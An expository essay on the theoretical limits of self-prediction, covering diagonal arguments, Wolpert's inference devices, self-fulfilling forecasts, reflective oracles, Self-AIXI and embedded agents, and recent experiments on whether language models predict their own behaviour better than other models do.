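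*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any predictor that always answers by a deadline into a laboratory version of the box. Kleene's recursion theorem makes a description of the experiment available to the experiment's own controller. The controller runs the predictor on this description, then adjusts an optical instrument so that a single photon reaches the detector the predictor did not name. Wani and colleagues' remedy is to block the path from the description, through the predictor, to the controls during the same run. The controller may still store the description and use it to set up later runs.

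### Simulating the simulation

Self-simulation fails even if the system would gladly do what the forecast says. A program that finishes after T steps cannot simulate all T of them and then act. Suppose that a decision takes 1,000 steps, and that a simulator needs ten steps for every step it covers. An outside computer 100 times as fast as the agent can finish the simulation while the agent takes 100 steps, well before the agent decides. If the agent runs the simulation itself as part of the decision, the decision becomes longer and the simulation has to cover more:

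| Steps the simulation covers | Steps the simulation takes | Length of the whole decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 11,000 | 110,000 | 111,000 |
| 111,000 | 1,110,000 | 1,111,000 |

The simulation never covers the whole decision. If it did, the length T would satisfy

T = 1,000 + 10T

which has no positive solution. A faster processor doesn't help the agent, because it speeds up the decision and the simulation equally.

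If a decision takes 1,000 steps apart from forecasting, and a rough model uses one step to forecast every ten, the total number of steps is T = 1,000 + T/10, or about 1,111. The agent can therefore spend about 111 steps on a rough forecast of its entire decision, including the forecasting itself.

Lloyd proves that no general method, even one that avoids simulating every step, can always find the exact answer in time. The proof concerns programs that have to answer yes or no within T steps, where silence counts as no. If a forecaster could work out any such program's answer to any question within T steps, we could write a program g that takes the number of a program, forecasts what that program answers when given its own number, and answers the opposite. Reversing the answer takes essentially no extra time, so g is also one of these programs. Given its own number, g would have to answer the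 opposite of what it answers, which is impossible. A general forecaster must therefore sometimes take longer than T steps, although a number of steps proportional to T² is enough to compute g.

Ismael objects that computing speed has nothing to do with why people cannot predict their own decisions. Someone with a very fast simulation could use its result to decide differently, and a solution to the halting problem would not change that. The objection is correct for agents inclined to defy forecasts, but Lloyd's limit also applies to agents that are not.

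*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) gives a further argument against self-prediction. Suppose a computer forecasts its own complete state twice as fast as time passes. After 5 seconds, it has computed its state at 10 seconds. That state contains a forecast for 20 seconds, which contains one for 40 seconds, and so on. A single forecast would contain the computer's whole future, which Syrakos considers impossible unless the computer is idle.

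A stopwatch is a counterexample to a universal time limit on self-prediction. If it reads 5 seconds, doubling the reading gives its reading at 10 seconds, and doubling again gives its reading at 20. Somebody has to interpret the result as a forecast, but Syrakos thinks the same is true of every computer. The stopwatch is so regular that a formula can replace the simulation. The time limit therefore applies to full simulation and to general methods, but not to every method for predicting a particular machine.

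### No forecaster for every program

Even with no deadline, no program can correctly predict the output of every program, including whether there will be any output. The proof is the same as for the halting problem, with "What will it print?" in place of "Will it halt?" Lloyd adds that better methods can fail less often, but every method must sometimes give a wrong answer or reply "I don't know".

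As with the halting problem, this does not make any particular program unpredictable. Lloyd recalls studying the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that anything was possible, and then always ordering the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order. She could predict his choice from his habits, without a method for predicting every diner's.

This limit also matters less than the time limit to a learner with a fixed lifetime. Anyone can find out what a program will be doing after a trillion steps by running a copy for that long. The questions that no general method can answer are about unlimited running time, such as whether the program will ever print a certain word.

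### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) found a version of the contradiction that does not depend on programs or on showing anyone a forecast. The paper starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions of the history. The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including the question. The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

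Let Γ be whatever the device is supposed to find out. The device infers Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

whenever X = x, Y is "yes" if Γ = γ, and "no" otherwise

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a tiny example with three histories. Here it is with Γ as the state of the sky at noon:

| History | Setup | Answer | Sky at noon |
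|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | clear |
| b | 2 | no | clear |
| c | 1 | no | cloudy |

Setup 1 gives the right answer to "Will the sky be clear?" in both histories where it occurs. Setup 2 gives the right answer to "Will the sky be cloudy?" in history b. The device therefore infers the sky. A device can meet this standard by luck. With setup 2, for instance, the device always answers "no". But such a lenient standard makes an impossibility result stronger, because a device that fails it would also fail any stricter one.

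No device can infer its own conclusion. If Γ is Y, one of its possible values is "no", so the device would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when its answer is "no", which is impossible. The yes-or-no function that the device cannot match is the negation of its own conclusion.

The same trick works for a question about the future. Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question at 11:00, in a deterministic world where different states never lead to the same later state. Some set of states contains every state the world could be in at noon if the computer answers "yes". The question is whether the world at noon will be outside this set. Either answer is wrong, because the world will be inside the set if the computer answers "yes" and outside it if the computer answers "no".

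The proof assumes nothing about computing power or speed. It would hold even for a computer that could solve the halting problem, and even if somebody had put the correct answer into its program. Building more devices to cover the first one's failures, with an overseer to choose among them, does not help either. Wolpert points out that the whole collection is itself a single device with its own conclusion, just as a predictor that keeps repairing itself is still one predictor.

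Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob whether Alice is answering "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is answering "no". At least one of them must be wrong. If Bob correctly answers "yes", Alice is answering "yes", which is wrong because Bob is not answering "no". If Bob correctly answers "no", Alice is answering "no", which is wrong because Bob is answering "no".

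Smullyan's theorem allows a learner and a program that improves it to each contain the other's text. But if people can set them up independently, they cannot both be guaranteed to answer every question about each other's answers, though one of them might be. Wolpert shows that for anything that can take at least two values, some possible device infers it, so a separate observer may be able to answer the questions that a learner cannot.

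### What the paradox shows

Philosophers disagree about whether the box with two lights reveals anything about determinism. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers stressed in 2010 that when a predictor is embedded in the world, its forecast is a physical event and can affect what it predicts. An external predictor, which observes the world without affecting it, could foresee both the embedded predictor's mistake and the colour of the flash. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts this distinction but thinks it leaves open why an embedded perfect predictor and a working box cannot exist in the same world.

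Ismael has proposed two answers. In a 2016 book, she used the paradox to support the view that laws of nature are patterns in everything that ever happens, much as being a tragedy is a feature of *Hamlet* as a whole. On this view, laws do not force events to happen. Dorst defends this answer because it means that what the box does later helps determine what the laws are, so a predictor cannot know all the laws before the box flashes.

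In 2019, Ismael argued that a predictor is limited by its incomplete knowledge of events. The laws of nature determine the future only from the total state of the universe, and a predictor inside the universe can never establish that it knows about every event. However much it knows about the past, an influence it has not yet detected could still arrive and change the outcome.

This is a good reason to doubt that anything could predict the whole universe, but much weaker predictors also fail with the box. Dorst makes a similar point about errors of measurement. Somebody can build a sturdy box whose flash comes soon and does not depend on tiny differences. A predictor could know everything relevant about this box and still fail. Ismael's analysis explains this case too, because the forecast is one of the causes of the flash, and more knowledge of the past cannot remove its effect.

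Victor Gijsbers connects the paradox with the halting problem, and Dorst agrees that the two have the same structure. Syrakos objects that the halting theorem is about what a program will ever do, whereas the box flashes at a known time. Syrakos is right about the box. Both arguments depend on reversing an answer, but the box does this in one step, and its wiring can be fully understood.

Syrakos thinks the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to make the prediction false. In one of his examples, a physics student has to predict what a timer will show when a pencil hits the ground after falling one metre. The student must indicate the prediction by holding the pencil for that many seconds before letting go. The fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so the timer always shows about 0.45 seconds more than the prediction, even though the fall itself is predictable.

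This reading explains the box's behaviour best, because it requires no theory of laws and no missing information. Dorst grants that the predictor and the box cannot logically coexist, but would still prefer an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer proofs that show why a theorem is true. The explanation is that the rules require a fixed point, a forecast that the box's response leaves unchanged, and none exists because the box reverses every forecast.

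### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers see a conflict between prediction and choice even when nobody tries to defy the prediction. Oldenquist reports Richard Taylor's claim that people cannot deliberate about whether to do something if they already know they will do it. Isaac Levi and other decision theorists extended the claim, arguing that people cannot assign probabilities to their options while still deliberating.

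One argument for this is about betting. The odds someone accepts on rain normally show how likely she thinks rain is. But suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and someone offers her a bet that pays $5 if she picks tea. The bet gives her a reason to pick tea, so accepting it does not show how likely she thought she was to pick tea before the offer.

The argument shows that bets measure such probabilities poorly, but it does not show that people have none. If Ann has picked coffee on 19 of the last 20 mornings, she can expect to pick it again and still consider tea. Oldenquist adds that even a person who has decided does not know what she will do, since she may change her mind or die before acting.

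Ismael describes a way to choose that does not require predicting the choice. Suppose a machine must answer the question "What are you about to display?" Whatever it displays is correct, so it can pick the answer with the best consequences. She regards a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind. An agent can treat its choice as free and forecast what would follow from each option. Those forecasts can be uncertain. For example, a person who decides to exercise more this month may not manage it. The agent needs a probability for each outcome given each choice, but not for the choice itself.

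This works for the agent's current choice, but the agent may also need to predict its choices at other times. For instance, the agent that had to press a button twice without remembering the first press based each choice on a probability for the other.

### What a learner can forecast about itself

Suppose a learner has to pick which of two changes to its learning method will give it the lower error after a year. An exact forecast would have to cover all its later changes, including the forecasts on which it will base them. The learner cannot simulate all of that before it chooses.

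A learner also cannot know now what it will only discover later, a point that Oldenquist attributes to Popper. If it could state today the exact formula it will learn by next week, it would already have the formula. But it could still forecast that its error will fall from 10% to about 5% if similar changes have had that effect before.

The learner can use conditional forecasts without contradiction. For example, it might estimate that its error will be 5% after change A and 7% after change B. Picking A doesn't make either estimate false. The learner can make these estimates through finite tests, such as running a changed subroutine on a thousand inputs or training a small copy of itself for an hour. However, a small copy may respond to a change differently from the full learner.

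A separate system can forecast which change the learner will pick, as long as the learner does not see the forecast before choosing. Oldenquist suggests that the forecaster could work in a dungeon or on a distant planet. The forecast could also be sealed in a file that people open after the choice. They could then check how well they understand the learner, although the learner could not use the forecast to make that choice.

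Showing the learner a forecast is also harmless if the learner has no tendency to defy forecasts. If change A is better, a learner that picks the better change will pick A even after reading that it will. But showing a forecast can make it false even without defiance. A learner that expects to fail next month's geometry problems may practise geometry and pass, in which case the forecast was wrong but useful.

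A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect. Wolpert cites engineers' methods for adaptive control as a counterexample to the claim that a prediction can never take account of its own influence. Suppose a learner practises more when it sees a lower forecast, and solves (90 − p/2)% of the problems after reading that it will solve p%. A forecast of 20% leads to a result of 80%, and a forecast of 100% leads to 40%, but a forecast of 60% is correct.

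## Predicting oneself consistently with probabilities

A learner that practises more after reading a poor forecast can still have a correct forecast, if some forecast remains true after the learner reacts to it. Economists studied the same question for public forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people who read them act on them. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, proved that a published forecast can be correct if the reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

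### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Simon wrote about election polls. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote depends on the published forecast p as follows:

r(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.8 − 0.5p, so p is 0.8/1.5, or about 53.3%.

Every continuous reaction has at least one such forecast. The result is always between 0% and 100%, so the result minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0% and at most zero when the forecast is 100%. Because this difference changes without jumps, it must equal zero at some forecast. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several forecasts at once.

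A correct forecast may exist even if no one can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. Trial and error works in the example. A forecaster who starts at 40% and publishes each result as the next forecast will publish 60%, 50%, 55% and so on, halving the error each time. But if the reaction is r(p) = 1 − p, the same method alternates between 40% and 60% forever, although 50% would be correct.

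If the reaction has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters turn out after a forecast of 50% or less and stay at home after a higher one. She gets 80% of the vote in the first case and 30% in the second. Every forecast up to 50% is then too low, and every forecast above 50% is too high.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* disputes Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem. One possible objection is that votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate reacts continuously. This objection is serious when many voters react to the same threshold, such as 50%. If voters change their minds at different forecasts, it matters little, because the result moves by one vote at a time and some forecast is within one vote of being right. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a general model of an economy under uncertainty,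 a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Random forecasts offer a way round jumps. Suppose the forecaster publishes 50% before about 41% of elections and 51% before the rest, choosing at random each time. The average forecast and the average result are then both about 50.6%. The individual forecasts are still far off, because the candidate gets 80% after a forecast of 50% and 30% after a forecast of 51%. These errors cancel out in a test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike, but they are large in a test that separates the two groups.

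*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program can find randomized forecasts that pass a chosen set of such tests, however people react, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. The program learns by publishing forecasts and observing the results, so it does not need a formula for how people react. For many sets of tests, quadrupling the number of observations halves the error. The papers from 1954 proved only that correct forecasts exist.

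Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be useless. Imagine a tutor whose students' true chance of passing is always whatever he announces. If he tells everyone 50%, half of them pass and his forecast is correct, but it does not indicate who will pass. If he tells everyone 100%, they all pass and he makes no errors. Both forecasts are fixed points, so requiring a forecast to be correct does not select the better one. Palacio-Vera finds something similar in groups of people who copy what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run. In such groups, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible.

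### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

A program that does the opposite of a yes-or-no forecast makes either answer wrong, and there is no answer in between that could be right. The election with a jump has the same problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supplies the values in between by making the answers random.

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle alone. A reflective oracle receives the text of a program M and a number p, and it answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability above p. M may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. For programs that always halt and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

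- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is below p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle for the halting problem would not be enough, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that consult the same oracle.

Suppose a program L asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and then does the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". L can include its own text in the question by Kleene's recursion theorem.

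| Chance that the oracle answers "yes" | Chance that L outputs 1 | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always "yes" |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Always "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Any odds |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | Always "no" |
| 1 | 0 | Always "no" |

Only the middle row is consistent. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, L outputs 1 half the time, and the rules then allow the oracle to answer "yes" with any probability, including one half.

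The oracle is right about the odds of what L will do, but it does not predict a particular run, since L always contradicts the answer it gets. It would also fail against the box with two lights if it had to name a colour. L cannot change the odds by contradicting an answer, because every answer comes from a fresh coin flip. L can query the oracle about 0.49, 0.499 and so on to narrow down its own probability as far as it likes, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly one half. Christiano's probabilities for self-referring statements rely on the same difference between arbitrary precision and perfect precision.

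A stronger version of the rules covers programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may treat the program's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, provided it uses the same number for every question about that program. It therefore gives definite odds for every program without revealing which programs halt.

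### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof starts with an enormous table. For every possible question, the table contains a probability that the oracle answers "yes". For every program, including every stage at which a program might be partway through a run, it contains a probability that the program outputs 1. Any table can be revised by these rules:

1. If a program's next step is an ordinary one, give the program the old table's probability for the stage it reaches.
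2. If the next step is a coin flip, take the average of the two stages that could follow.
3. If the next step is a question to the oracle, take the average again, weighted by the old table's chance of each answer.
4. For each question about M and p, enter 1 if the old table puts M above p, 0 if it puts M below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it puts M exactly at p.

A table that is one of its own permitted revisions describes a reflective oracle. Such a table can exist because of the freedom in the last rule. This freedom is like letting a forecast of exactly 50% in the election with a jump lead to any result from 30% to 80%, which makes the forecast of 50% a fixed point.

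Brouwer's theorem requires a single outcome for each starting point. Shizuo Kakutani extended it to rules that permit a range of outcomes, as long as the range has no gaps and changes in a suitably regular way. Ky Fan then extended Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many numbers. Fan's version guarantees that a self-consistent table exists, but the proof does not calculate any of its entries.

There are usually many such tables. If a program asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the answer, the oracle can consistently answer "yes" always, never or half the time. As with the stationary distributions in Demski's scheme, the choice among these tables has to come from outside the fixed-point condition.

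Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Their program builds a sequence of partial oracles, where the k-th covers the first k questions on a fixed list, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The sequence converges to a complete reflective oracle, but the program gives no signal when a particular answer is final. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable, because an oracle can assign any probability to a program that never halts, including probabilities that no computer could work out even in the limit.

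### Agents that predict one another

An agent that consults a reflective oracle can predict a world that contains other agents of the same kind. If each agent instead simulated the others to decide what to do, it would simulate them simulating it, and none would ever act. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that outputs 1 with probability

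(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

This probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if u₁ is 0.7 and u₀ is 0.3, the probability is 0.7. The agent asks the oracle whether E's probability is above one half and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes", so it never has to run E.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first player were even slightly more likely to show heads, the second would always show tails, and the first would then want to show tails too. The oracle is consistent only if both players choose at random with equal odds. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every equilibrium of a game,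 some oracle leads the agents to play it. When two cars meet on a narrow road, for instance, both drivers keep left under one oracle and right under another.

These agents already know each other's programs, but a learner has to discover how others behave, which leads to the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who learn by Bayes' rule will come close to a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if each starts by assigning some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Since the others are also learning, each player's hypotheses must include agents that learn using hypotheses like its own.

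Small examples are easy to construct. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose they play repeatedly, and the only strategies are to cooperate until some round t or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and to defect from then on. A player who is unsure of the other's t has a best reply of the same form, perhaps defecting one round earlier than he expects the other to. The set of strategies therefore contains its own best replies, but it covers only one game and very few of the ways to play it.

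Solomonoff's prior covers every computable strategy, but a player who used it would not be computable and so would fall outside its own hypotheses. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to one such oracle can carry out. This set contains every computable strategy, a strategy that works as a weighted mixture of the whole set, and the best replies to beliefs based on that mixture. Kleene's theorem allows the program for the mixture to use its own text, and the program consults the oracle about itself instead of running itself.

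Putnam's construction no longer makes the mixture fail. A program in the set can consult the oracle about the mixture's prediction and do whatever the mixture gives the lower probability. But the mixture learns to predict every program in the set, so in the long run its predictions can match the program's behavior only if the program's moves are coin flips and the mixture gives them even odds.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that if Bayesian players with these beliefs know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play nearly as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The result for players who do not know the game, or even that other players exist, uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to the player's current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The chance that each player's strategy is close to a best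 reply tends to 1. Leike and his co-authors had this second result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

Economists had proved that solutions of this kind were impossible under certain conditions. John Nachbar's theorems assume, roughly, that for every random strategy in the set there is a predictable one that makes only moves the random strategy also makes fairly often. The set built with a reflective oracle does not meet this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the t-th program on a list would do. Every predictable program on the list therefore eventually makes a move that this strategy never makes.

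A different argument, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that if tiny random amounts change the players' rewards, two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so players in matching pennies have no reason to choose at random and cannot learn to predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their countable set of hypotheses excludes arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the values are exactly equal. This adjustment is a strong requirement on the oracle. All players must also consult the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for separate people but consider reasonable for an agent that predicts itself.

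### Acting by predicting one's own actions

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to predict its environment and then considers every possible course of action. It has to plan again after each observation. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced the planning with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own behaviour. For each available action a, it estimates

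Q(a) = the expected reward if it takes a now and afterwards acts as it predicts it will

It takes the action with the highest Q, and its model of itself then learns from that choice. Programs such as MuZero, which learned to play Go and chess, do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves their search will find.

Self-AIXI does not have to predict the choice it is currently making, so it avoids the dispute over whether an agent can predict its own choice while deliberating. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a door with a reward of 1 and a corridor leading to two more doors, with rewards of 3 and 0. AIXI assumes that it will choose the better door later, so it values the corridor at 3. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50% probability to choosing the better door, it values the corridor at 1.5, which is still more than 1, so it goes in. Once there, it compares the two rewards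 and chooses the 3. As it learns to predict this choice, its estimate of the corridor's value rises towards 3.

If it starts by giving itself only a 20% chance of choosing well, it values the corridor at 0.6 and takes the first door. It then never observes that it would have done so. Unless its other choices teach it what it would do in the corridor, it can keep taking the reward of 1 forever.

Catt and colleagues prove that, on average, Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to what AIXI would expect from the same point on. The proof has three main conditions:

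- The hypotheses about the environment include the true one.
- The hypotheses about the agent's behaviour include the way Self-AIXI actually behaves.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy". After the action for which its predicted behaviour falls furthest short of the best possible, the shortfall must not be much larger, on average, than after the actions it takes. If rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, the ratio has to stay below about 1.11.

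The last condition excludes cases like the neglected corridor. Catt and colleagues expect it to hold except in some exotic classes of environment, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of strategies and environments. The second condition is another grain-of-truth problem. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable class to later work, and Wyeth and colleagues supplied one. With a shared reflective oracle, a version of Self-AIXI belongs to its own class of possible behaviours. Wyeth and colleagues also corrected the formula for Q, which in the original paper ignored the latest action when predicting later ones.

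Matching AIXI does not guarantee the best behaviour in the real environment, because AIXI itself may never try an action that would have earned more reward. In its full form, Self-AIXI is no easier to compute than AIXI, since it averages over all programs twice. It is limit-computable with a suitable oracle. Catt and colleagues built a small approximation of Self-AIXI and compared it with an approximation of AIXI that plans ahead. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three test environments and equally well in the other two. This suggests that the approach can work, even though the proof does not cover the approximation.

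### One model of the agent and the world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and a single mixture of these hypotheses predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. The agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world.

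This changes how the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player runs the same program and will make the same choice, and a 20% chance that the two are unrelated. It has no idea yet which choice either will make. Its mixture then gives these probabilities:

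| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, so cooperating is worth 2.7. If it defects, that probability is 0.1 and defecting is worth 1.4, so the agent cooperates. An agent with two separate mixtures would assign the same probability to the other player's cooperation whichever action it took, so defecting would always be worth more.

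Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not change what the other player does, so defecting earns more in every case. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent is part of the world and that similar agents do behave alike, for instance because they are copies of one AI model. The two sides disagree about what makes a choice rational, and better predictions would not settle this because both can accept the probabilities in the table.

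Solomonoff's prior favours universes with similar agents, so the similarity does not have to be assumed separately. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents because one piece of program can serve for both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

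Their main result on behaviour is that agents of this kind converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which every agent acts as well as it can according to its own beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with other agents' actions. These beliefs need not be right about actions that the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates may believe that if it defected, the other player would too, and never find out whether this is true. The result assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture includes the universe the agent is in. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to satisfy this assumption while covering all computable universes, so no program can run the ideal agent exactly.

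### Self-models on a limited budget

Real agents have neither an oracle nor unlimited time. *World-models containing self-models*, an online post with a discussion, argues that ordinary agents can learn about themselves along with the rest of the world. The post describes an agent that plans with a learned model of what each action leads to. One action gives a large reward but then forces the agent to do nothing until the end of the episode.

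Suppose an episode has ten steps, an ordinary action gives a reward of 1, and the special action gives a reward of 4. The planner assumes that it will still be free to act after the special action, so it expects 4 + 9 = 13 from taking that action first. It gets only 4, because it is then forced to be inactive, whereas ten ordinary actions would have given 10. More experience does not help, because the model already predicts the effects of each action correctly but does not predict which actions the agent will take. The proposed remedy is a second model that predicts the next state from the present one without the action as input, and so has to learn the agent's behaviour, including the forced inactivity.

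Jessica Taylor replied that such a model treats the agent as a pattern in the data. If some detail of the agent's code will affect what happens later, the model cannot work that out before the code runs. She also gave a reason why a fuller self-model is difficult. An agent that tests every hypothesis of up to l bits, running each for t steps, takes about 2ˡ · t steps. With 20-bit hypotheses and 1,000 steps each, that is about a billion steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent must predict what this billion-step calculation will do in only 1,000 steps of its own.

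Reflective oracles do not show how to do this. A weak agent with access to one can look up the probabilities of a much cleverer agent's actions, but Taylor saw no obvious equivalent for agents with limited computing power. The author agreed that the underlying problem is how to reason about calculations too large to carry out. Logical induction assigns probabilities to the results of such calculations, but there is no useful guarantee of how soon those probabilities become reliable.

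### Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

A language model is a practical case of an approximate self-model, because researchers can ask it what it would answer and then check. Accurate predictions alone are little evidence of self-knowledge, since an outsider with enough examples can also predict a model's answers. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues therefore trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model made more accurate predictions than the second, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that others do not get from its behaviour.

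Later work has challenged both the result and its interpretation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 test in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The same researchers also found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every model is most similar to itself, and that the researchers found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would account for. A model could therefore predict itself well by answering the question and reporting what it would say, without examining how it reached the answer.

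*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test that makes this shortcut less useful. A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks words. Four models wrote sentences at low temperatures (0.5 or below) or high ones (1.5 or above) and had to report whether the temperature was low or high. The same models then judged the temperature of their own and other models' sentences from the text alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.

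This test is hard because the temperature is applied after the model calculates its probabilities for the next word, so the model may contain no information about the temperature to report. Failing the test does not show that models lack access to their preferences or plans.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) directly repeated the two-model comparison and also found no privileged access. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and, in separate runs, each other's. Training improved the predictions substantially, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) points out that the earlier test on grammar also used smaller models. Both models here have about eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

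Other evidence from 2026 favours privileged access. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their answers, and a model from a different family used the explanations to predict their behaviour. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful for this than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some models could have gained an advantage from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce none, also had a significant advantage.

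*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which researchers trained models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much one feature of an option should count relative to another. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy, although they could not see their earlier choices. Common sense did not help in guessing the weights, as untrained models' guesses had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the true values. But training could also have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they recalled without observing how they made a decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* counts a report as introspection only if it involves both privileged access and this kind of observation, and it considers the second condition unproven here.

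The different results are compatible if access depends on the task, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also concludes. In their work on self-simulating programs, Zhang and colleagues say that current language models are capable only of "quasi-introspection". They list the models' incomplete access to their own workings and limited depth of computation among the likely causes.

A learner that has to choose between changes to itself needs accurate forecasts more than it needs privileged access. If an outsider with the same records predicts just as well, the outsider can supply the forecasts, and people can check them before the learner uses them. But these experiments measured how well models predict the behaviour they already have. To choose a change, the learner needs a forecast of how it would behave after the change, and neither it nor the outsider has records of that yet.
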